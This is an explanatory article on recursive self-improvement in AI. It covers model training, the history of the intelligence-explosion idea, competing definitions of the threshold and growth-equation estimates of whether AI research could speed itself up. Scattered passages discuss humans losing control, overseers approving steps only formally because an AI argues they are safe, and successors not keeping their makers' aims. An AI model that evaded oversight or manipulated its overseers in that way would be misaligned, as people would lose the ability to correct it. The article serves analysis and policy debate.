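# Recursive self-improvement in AI: the threshold at which AI agents could build more capable successors, and the case for stopping before it

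## How AI models are made, and the idea of machines that build better machines

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more with the ones after that. It comes in degrees. An AI company whose programmers let a model write some of their code already has a little of it. In full RSI, an AI system designs, trains and tests the next model, its successor, without needing any human work. People worry about this mainly because each round could make the next one faster, and because humans could lose control of what the later systems do. Some people therefore want development to stop before AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) can build more capable successors by themselves. Building a successor involves much more than writing a program, so judging that proposal takes some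 knowledge of the process.

### From a design to a released model

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. A comparatively short program uses them to turn an input into an output. A training procedure starts with random parameters and adjusts them in small steps to improve the outputs. Developers write the procedure, supply the examples and decide what counts as an improvement, and computers find the parameters.

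Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them, publish little about how they do it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has been far more open about a family of smaller models, and its report *Olmo 3* (2025) lays out the usual order of training steps.

Researchers begin by choosing the model's architecture, the number of parameters and the amount of data. For Olmo 3, they chose models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy the project used. Both are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Most design work consists of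 much smaller choices, which researchers test on small models first because a mistake at full size is expensive.

Developers and data workers then collect raw text, clean it and put it into a format that a model can learn from, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Much of the text comes from the internet. Teams write filters to remove duplicates and harmful material, and people still label many examples by hand. AI models now produce some of the data too. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU hours on a supercomputer to generate artificial training examples. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computation, and a single one would need about 560 years to do that much.

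The next stage is pretraining, a long run in which the model repeatedly receives a passage of text and predicts the next fragment. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. This happens an enormous number of times, with no person involved in any single step. Engineers spread the computation over thousands of chips and restart it after crashes, while researchers watch the measurements and decide whether to change anything. Olmo 3 then went through two shorter phases, one on more carefully selected material and one on long documents to help the models handle more text at once.

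Pretraining a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, meaning the hardware and running time available for training models, running experiments and operating agents. Developers have to ration compute because chips used for the main training run can't be used to test new ideas at the same time. Compute therefore limits the pace of research as well as the size of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that pretraining is particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing resources, so governments can use such policies to influence it.

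A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers train it further, first on worked examples to imitate and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Researchers assemble problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. A generator runs the model on these problems and collects its attempts, and a checker scores them. A trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* found that, for Olmo 3, generating the attempts took most of the time and energy. The Olmo 3 team also discarded problems that the model already solved too often, because there was little left to learn from them.

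Developers also use this later training for much of their work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. For example, they reward honest answers, then test whether the model is still honest in situations the training did not cover. But training acts only on behaviour that a person or program can score. A model may score well for reasons its makers did not have in mind, and nobody can yet reliably determine its aims by examining its parameters.

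Testing goes on throughout but matters most near the end. Many tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. SWE-bench, a common benchmark for programming, gives a model the code and a bug report from a real software project, and the model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. Other tests check for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Software does most of the running and scoring, while people choose the tests and decide whether the results are good enough to release the model.

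By then the company's own staff may have been using the model for some time. This is called internal deployment, and it often happens before or without public release. Anthropic records the date its employees got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release date. The interval matters for RSI because the first people to work with a new model are often the people making the next one. Developers continue to monitor and update the model after release, and in practice the stages overlap and repeat.

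### Engineering and research

Anthropic divides the work in all these stages into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, which includes keeping ten thousand chips synchronized during pretraining. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next, such as training the next model on twice as much mathematics.

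The line between them is not sharp, since engineers also have to decide what is worth doing. At Anthropic, a new employee typically gets a task that somebody else has specified, such as fixing a button that doesn't work. More experienced employees get a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. It takes minutes to check whether the button works, but it may take a year to learn whether the team built the right thing, and no one can write a short program to check that.

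That difference in checkability is behind a common doubt about RSI. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio credits trial-and-reward training with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a machine can verify the answer. Salvaggio argues that this progress doesn't show that models are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Some months earlier, Anthropic had answered a version of this objection, arguing that breakthroughs are rare, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that its models do this work well. The disagreement is therefore partly about AI models and partly about how much of research depends on judgement that nobody can score.

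### Turing, Good and Yudkowsky

Yampolskiy (2015) remarks in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists have dreamed of software that improves itself since the field began. Alan Turing came close to the idea in a talk for a BBC radio programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), in which he proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, which is recognisably training by reward. Late in its education, the machine would probably have studied how best to make its own choices. Turing expected that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. However, he imagined machines improving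 by conversing with one another, not by designing new machines.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Turing, described machines that design better machines in a June 1959 lecture at IBM's research centre, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good said that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In the same lecture, Good raised the concern now called alignment. Whether the explosion led to utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, Good said, and the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

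*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the most quoted version of the idea of machines that build better machines. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.

The first is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". This is hard to dispute given the definition. People designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work unless their design is already at some limit.

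The second step is repetition. The improved machine is a better designer than the one that built it, so it can build a better machine in turn. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" but left the repetition implicit. Ord (2026) makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describing a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, and so on, each more capable at AI research than the one before.

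This second step needs a premise that the first does not provide. Each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount, or take longer to do it, and the series would then continue without an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, who restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010), called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. As quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a chronology of the field's vocabulary, it holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his famous passage, Good wrote "unquestionably" instead of arguing for this premise. Whether it holds for real AI systems is largely a matter of measurement.

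Good's starting point, a machine that surpasses humans at everything, is also more than the loop requires. A machine that was very good at AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI models, might be enough even if it was bad at law or poetry. The 1959 lecture, which describes a machine that is merely "good enough", is closer to what people discuss today.

Skill at some other task is not enough, though, even if a machine acquires it alone. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* introduces Good's idea through AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system from the laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without human examples, by playing against itself millions of times, and soon beat the earlier programs that had beaten the best human players. But getting better at Go did not make it better at building Go programs, so its progress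 did not feed back into its own design in the way Good had in mind.

The term "recursive self-improvement" came later, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Ord traces it to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), whose glossary defines a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and "recursive self-improvement". The wording had not yet settled, and Yudkowsky also uses "recursive self-enhancement" in the same document. Cunningham's chronology instead starts the term's history with a chapter Yudkowsky published in 2007.

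Yudkowsky pictured a single program that modifies itself and rapidly becomes superintelligent. AI developers now usually get a much better model by training a new one instead, because a model's abilities are spread over billions of parameters that neither people nor machines can edit line by line. Existing models help by writing code for that training, producing data or running tests. The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is therefore used loosely, and Ord applies the term both to a system that improves its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system.

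### How the question left theory

For a long time, there were few examples of AI contributing to AI research. Ord lists some early ones, including a 2016 project that used machine learning to find better procedures for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. In each, human researchers applied a specialised system to one component and continued to do the rest of the work themselves.

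Agents changed this, because they could do the ordinary work of a software company. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or starting a test, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Anthropic describes this shift among its own staff. From 2023 they copied short snippets of code from chatbots into their text editors. In 2025 agents began to write and edit code by themselves, sometimes whole files. By mid-2026 agents were also running the code and delegating hours of work to other agents.

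Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent. In October 2025, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described the stage in between as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted in Scientific American. When Anthropic published its figures in June 2026, the term "recursive self-improvement", until then used by theorists, "erupted on social media", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

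The share of merged code mainly reflects engineering work. Anthropic was more reserved about research in the same report. It said Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remained far behind them in judging which goals to pursue. The company regarded that gap as what still separated its models from a system that could design its own successor.

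## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and where the threshold might lie

Whether Anthropic was already practising RSI when it published its figures in June 2026 depends on the definition. Ord's broad definition covers a laboratory where humans still do almost all the work, and it applies even if AI only speeds research up by some multiple or the gains soon taper off. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that no such system exists yet. Press coverage tends to follow the narrower usage. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer for the news site Axios, describes RSI as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance.

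Both usages are reasonable, but they are easy to confuse. Someone who says that RSI has begun may mean only that AI now speeds up AI research, while a listener might imagine a laboratory without people. According to Cunningham, Jack Clark of Anthropic has tried to distinguish the two by calling them "prosaic" and "maximalist" RSI. The broad sense is more useful for describing what companies do now, and full RSI is the end point that Anthropic has in mind.

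### From a little help to full RSI

One way to place a company between those extremes is to look at who checks the AI's work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes three arrangements. A person may review every change. Software may score the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Or the system may generate, check and apply its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers describe the second arrangement, but the most advanced work happens inside companies, and outsiders can see only what the companies publish.

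The researcher Ajeya Cotra asks instead what would happen if the humans were removed. In the definitions that Cunningham collects, machines reach "adequacy" in a field when they can just barely keep it going by themselves. They reach "parity" when removing them would slow the field more than removing all the humans would, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed it up. Applied to AI research, adequacy would be the weakest form of full RSI. AI agents would build the successor alone, but perhaps much more slowly than they would with people.

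Anthropic describes three possible futures, which differ in how far along this range AI development gets. In the first, the trend stalls. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or the world might run short of chips and electricity. Anthropic includes this future for completeness but considers it unlikely, since none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off. In Ord's terms, even this would be RSI, of the kind that fizzles out.

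In the second future, the gains compound, and AI systems do most of the development work while humans choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future. It also expects the unautomated parts of the work to slow the rest, and has already seen this happen. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck.

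In the third future, full RSI, AI systems build their successors, and the pace depends on how much compute they have and how quickly they find ways to use it better. AI systems run the laboratory, and people mostly oversee and verify its work. Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this future. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might grow more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

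The second and third futures could look alike from outside for quite a while, because both have rapid progress and few people doing hands-on work. They differ in whether the remaining people contribute something the AI systems could not supply.

### Telling RSI from routine development

Programmers have always used software to make better software, so a useful definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) has to exclude some cases of this. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, asks how to tell routine AI development from RSI. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* has a working definition that can serve as a test. Under it, an AI system has to improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable. The improved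 version then has to make further improvements, so that the gains compound.

The second requirement rules out a one-off speed-up. Suppose a coding assistant halves the time a laboratory needs to write its training software, but the resulting model is no better at such work than the assistant was. The laboratory would work faster from then on, but it wouldn't keep getting faster. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where the next system, built with the current one's help, needs less work to achieve an improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources. RSI requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. A rise in the share of research that AI performs is therefore not enough to establish RSI, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out.

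Automated tuning is a harder case. Before a training run, engineers choose settings such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step, and a search program can try thousands of combinations and keep the best. The resulting model is better, but the search program is unchanged and soon runs out of better settings to find. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yampolskiy classifies improvement within a fixed framework as "weak" RSI, from which he expects diminishing returns, and improvement in the ability to improve as "strong" RSI.

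Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, gives a similar example from ordinary programming. A compiler, which translates code into instructions a machine can run, can optimise its own code. It gains about 20 per cent, and then the improvement levels off. The compiler runs faster, but it is no better at finding optimisations.

AI can also help design the chips that train later models. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), counts this as a weak form of recursive improvement, along with automated tuning. Chip design meets the Institute's stricter test only if the models trained on the new chips then design better chips or improve AI in some other way. Each round also requires manufacturing new chips, and better design can speed that up only so much.

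Yudkowsky originally pictured recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a single program rewriting its own code. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that people misuse the term when they apply it to AI researchers replacing human ones. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the first kind "hard" RSI and the second "easy" RSI. In hard RSI, the new version keeps exactly the same memories and goals.

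The distinction matters, even though most people now use the term for both, because a newly trained successor need not have the same aims as the model that trained it. Automating AI research therefore does not guarantee that the successor will keep whatever alignment the first model had. A self-rewriting program would not entirely avoid this problem. Turchin observes that a program that edits its own core while running might crash, so it would have to work on a copy, and it might then be unable to turn the copy off.

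Genewein and colleagues describe two routes to RSI besides rewriting code. A model can produce data, such as proofs or worked solutions, that the next model learns from. A group of agents can also divide up its work and use the time this saves to specialise further. It is unclear how much the group route matters today, because most "specialised" agents are copies of one general model with different instructions.

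### Cases that strain the definitions

In an Anthropic experiment published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

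Under the strict definition, the experiment is not RSI because people chose the problem. Under the broad definition, it would count if its findings helped make better models that could then do more such research, but the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys.

"Humans choose the problem" can also describe very different amounts of work. It covers both a manager who tells a group of agents once a year to make the next model better and a researcher who picks a new question every morning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly requires anyone who claims that a process is autonomous to specify where and how much humans are involved.

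Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that tried in October 2026 to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. Its members soon realised that they had to be clearer about what RSI was. Does it count if people still do some of the steps, only provide more hardware, or only approve each step? Conitzer notes that AI already speeds up the process with people doing some of the steps.

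Providing hardware seems the easiest of these to settle. Full RSI concerns designing, training and testing a model, and an AI system could do all of that in a building that humans constructed. Approval is harder to settle. An official with the time and knowledge to refuse a proposal is doing a necessary part of the work. But Conitzer expects that people might stop understanding what they are approving and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. They would then be in the loop only formally. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail after software has labelled the defendant high-risk, who may never go against the label.

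Another awkward case is a model that improves its successor only at tasks unrelated to research. If Claude helped to train a model that was much better at drafting contracts but no better at AI R&D, AI would have contributed to an improvement, but the gain would not be recursive, because the next round would start with the same research ability as the last. Real successors rarely improve so narrowly. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at part of AI research, and how much this helps the next round depends on the parts that have not improved.

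### Whether there is a "self" that improves

Salvaggio raises a more basic objection by asking what the "self" in self-improvement is. Today's agents typically work as many copies of one trained model. Salvaggio argues that if they received nothing new from outside, they would converge on the same tasks and ideas. Self-improvement also requires a signal about which changes are improvements, and a way to change that signal. As evidence, Salvaggio cites a 2026 experiment in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents handled the engineering but did not change their approach when it was plainly failing.

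Genewein and colleagues say the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is purely structural, meaning that the process acts on itself, and that "auto-improvement" would work just as well. The loop requires AI research to produce systems that are better at AI research, but no single system has to persist from start to finish.

Salvaggio's point about the signal is much stronger. He takes it partly from Chen and colleagues, who found in a survey that self-improvement works best where there is a strict check, such as a program that verifies proofs, and worst where a model has only its own judgment to go on. Earlier research they review found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse.

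However, a loop can exclude people and still receive outside information. AlphaGo Zero played only against itself and kept improving, because the rules of Go determined who had won. Parts of AI research are similar, because a machine can measure whether a new training method produces a model that predicts text better for the same compute. The comparison fails when someone has to decide which question deserves an expensive experiment. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from checking results, and better checking does not solve it. Salvaggio's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that full RSI is close, but it has less force against a loop in which people still choose the questions.

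### Four readings of "the threshold"

The Institute for Security and Technology expects RSI to come from gains that build up across models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than from a single breakthrough. It says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. This is partly because people use "threshold" to mean any of four things.

| Reading | A company crosses the threshold when |
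|---|---|
| Capability | an AI agent could build a more capable successor by itself, whether or not anyone lets it |
| Practice | humans no longer do any needed part of the work |
| Dynamic | each gain in research ability leads to enough further gain for the loop to sustain itself |
| Observed speed | AI progress has become much faster than it used to be |

People who agree on what recursive self-improvement means may still set different thresholds for it. One capability definition from 2025 in Cunningham's chronology requires AI that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. Another from the same year requires enough AI to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much research labour.

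A company could meet one reading of the threshold without meeting the others. Suppose it has an agent that could build a better successor alone, but its rules require staff to choose every experiment. It has crossed the threshold in capability but not in practice. If good ideas are also becoming harder to find faster than the agent is getting better at finding them, the loop does not sustain itself. If chips are scarce as well, progress may be no faster than the year before.

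Removing people from the process does not guarantee a more capable successor. In a small experiment, Conitzer used an AI system as an ordinary customer and asked it to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so from that one prompt, without instructions on how to proceed. When Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried a variety of changes, apparently with some success. No human did any of the work after the request, but the new model was far less capable than the one that had made it. OpenAI, by contrast, works on much stronger models with people involved. According to an employee whom Scribner cites, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, but humans direct the experiments that the AI systems run.

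Progress can also speed up while people remain involved in the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they would previously have in two. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, as Salvaggio reports. The doubling is strong evidence that AI helps, but it does not establish whether each generation helps more than the last, as a self-sustaining loop would require.

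The proposal to stop before AI agents can build more capable successors by themselves defines the threshold by what agents are able to do. For people who mainly fear losing control, it also matters whether agents actually do all the work, because humans who still do a necessary part of it can refuse. A halt at full autonomy might come too late for those who mainly fear runaway speed, since self-improvement could start to sustain itself while humans were still taking part.

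### A boundary with no fixed level of intelligence

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) develops that last possibility into a theory of when self-sustaining improvement begins. When AI becomes slightly better at research, work on its successors becomes more productive, but some of the easier discoveries are also used up, so the next improvement takes more effort. Burtsev compares the two effects in a ratio called the recursive reproduction number, which is much like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If the ratio is above one, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next; if it is below one, the effect fades, although progress from other sources continues.

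Only gains that reach a successor count towards the ratio. An agent's idea doesn't count if it fails its tests or if nobody uses it in the next training run. A laboratory full of people can therefore have a stronger loop than a fully automated one, if it evaluates and adopts AI contributions efficiently and most of the automated laboratory's ideas go unused. This is why Burtsev locates the onset at a stability boundary and not at any particular level of intelligence. Two companies using the same model could be on opposite sides of that boundary.

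Fast progress is a poor guide to which side of the threshold a company is on. More chips, money or staff speed up research, but they also use up the easy discoveries faster, so in the simplest version of the theory they leave the ratio unchanged. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the ratio never reaches one, yet feedback from AI still brings forward artificial general intelligence (AI with broad competence across important tasks) by 2.7 years. In another, the ratio rises slightly above one, with no obvious takeoff when it crosses, and falls back well before artificial general intelligence arrives, though the improvement made in the meantime remains.

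Burtsev chose the values in these simulations to illustrate different patterns, and nobody has measured the corresponding quantities in a real laboratory. The theory gives good reason to think that the dynamic and capability thresholds need not coincide, but we cannot use it to tell which side of the boundary any company is on. Its simplest version also leaves out some effects of compute. For example, compute could strengthen the loop itself by shortening development cycles.

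The boundary can also be drawn around several companies. If laboratories learn from each other's publications, tools and former employees, an improvement at one can raise productivity at another and eventually benefit the first. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can then sustain the loop even when none of them could do so alone, so testing each company separately would miss it.

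## When a feedback loop in AI research would speed itself up

Burtsev's ratio compares AI's growing contribution to research with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Researchers also make this comparison with an older set of equations, which economists wrote to explain growth in whole economies. Much of the debate about an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less, depends on one number in those equations.

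The equations usually describe a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which all the gains come from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains the focus on software by noting that a company can use improved software in the next round of research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

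### How growth can feed on itself

The equations include a measure of progress, usually written A. In most versions, A is the efficiency of AI software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Its example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, developers could match GPT-2's performance at predicting text with about a 700th of the compute, so A had risen by a factor of about 700.

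The simplest model makes the speed of improvement depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^n

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k is a constant, and the exponent n measures how strongly past progress feeds into further progress. If n is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If n is one half, the yearly gains get bigger, but A grows only with the square of time and the percentage gain shrinks. If n is 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, like money earning a fixed rate of interest.

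Above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising. The curve then steepens so quickly that A passes every finite value before some fixed date. On a graph, that date is a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses, and mathematicians say that the model has a singularity there. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this in reality. Some limit would slow the growth first, as eventually happens with exponential growth. But the equation might still describe the growth well until then, and capability could increase very greatly in that time.

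### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Nothing in that model explains why n should have one value and not another. The usual explanation starts from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they get in each other's way or discover the same things.

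The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made and cannot repeat. They removed duplicated passages from their training text, and they corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed, A keeps rising but this rate falls. To keep the rate steady, a field has to keep adding researchers, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence of this in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. For the rate to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L.

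That ratio, λ/β, is the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### When software supplies the researchers

Jones's researchers were people, so their number depended on the human population. If AI systems did all the research, their number would depend on the software. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run twice as many AI researchers if each needed half as much compute. In symbols, L = CA, where C is the compute available for running them. Putting CA in place of L gives

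dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the first equation again, with n equal to 1+λ−β. That exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1. If r is 1.5, a doubling of research effort produces one and a half doublings of efficiency. The automated workforce grows by the same factor, which is more than the next doubling of effort requires. If r is 0.7, the workforce grows by only 0.7 of a doubling, which is less than the growth needed to double effort again.

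Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues, like most people who try to measure these things, use it for λ/β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, Ord's exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 2. From here on, r means only λ/β.

Setting λ to 1 makes the effect of r on the pace easiest to see. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months.

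| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4 months | 43 months | about 13 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 2.4 months | 11 days | about 13 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With r at 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would take about 14.5 months in total. With r at 0.7, AI systems still improve their successors, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The early stages look much alike, since the second doubling takes less than two months longer in the slowest case than in the fastest.

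### What researchers have estimated

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and existing estimates of how fast the field's software had become more efficient as the measure of results. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values of r and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

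The central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90 per cent intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and the data behind it are poor. Counting papers on language leaves out work from other fields, such as the computer vision research that contributed much to "residual connections", a design used in many language models. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, not yearly figures, so they had to assume steady progress. And their estimate of λ was above 1, which would mean that researchers become more productive when there are more of them, the reverse of duplicated effort. They call this unrealistic but hope that the ratio is more reliable than the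 separate exponents.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency was roughly tripling every year, but so was effort by this measure, which gives an r of about 0.96. This may be too low, because OpenAI also draws on academic research. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would reduce the growth in effort and raise r. But Ho and Whitfill also calculate that a moderate dependence on compute for experiments would cut all their estimates to a third, which would put them below 1.

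Tadepalli lists estimates of r from other researchers. Davidson and Houlden put it at 1.2 for computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho put it at 0.83 for computer chess, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. Chess has by far the best data, because the ratings of chess programs give a continuous record of progress. Its estimate below 1 is slight evidence against an explosion, although a chess program is very different from a language model.

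Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, is the newest. Earlier estimates measured the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model, which may fall at a different rate. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on how fast the compute needed to run openly available models has fallen for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Because that record is short and covers few models, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training compute. Dividing the result by the growth in staff at leading laboratories gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At an r of 1.07, doubling research effort would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 the loop needs to sustain itself.

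Chan and colleagues point out that estimates of r could be too high or too low. The data come from years when compute was growing very fast, so the gains attributed to software may include some that came from more chips, which would make r look too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after pretraining, which would make r look too low. Nobody can yet tell whether r is 0.9 or 1.1, and these values lead to opposite outcomes in the long run.

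### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields, so r is about 1.4. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that if these estimates are right, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling would take 76 per cent as long.

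Efficiency has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to increase tenfold. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace for training. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months. At that point, AI would make as much progress in five weeks as it now makes in a year.

The calculation starts from full automation and assumes that r stays constant, although physical limits must eventually bring it below 1. It also leaves out other possible obstacles, such as a shortage of compute, tasks that AI cannot do and the length of training runs.

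The 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β, which is less certain than their ratio. If r stays the same but λ is 1, the highest value that Jones's reasoning about duplication allows, the tenfold pace takes about 23 months to arrive. The figure also depends on the starting speed. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth that include 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale and tenfold a year for the whole development process. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 35 months at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one. These changes are modest compared with the effect of r itself, since the pace would never increase if r were 1.

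In the same model, the asymptote comes only about two months after the tenfold pace, which is a reason to doubt the last part of the curve even if one accepts the estimates.

### Why an asymptote is harder to reach than the equations suggest

In the model dA/dt = kA^n, any growth faster than exponential makes A reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the formula. If dA/dt = A log A, for instance, A grows as the exponential of an exponential, so its growth rate keeps rising but A is still finite at every date.

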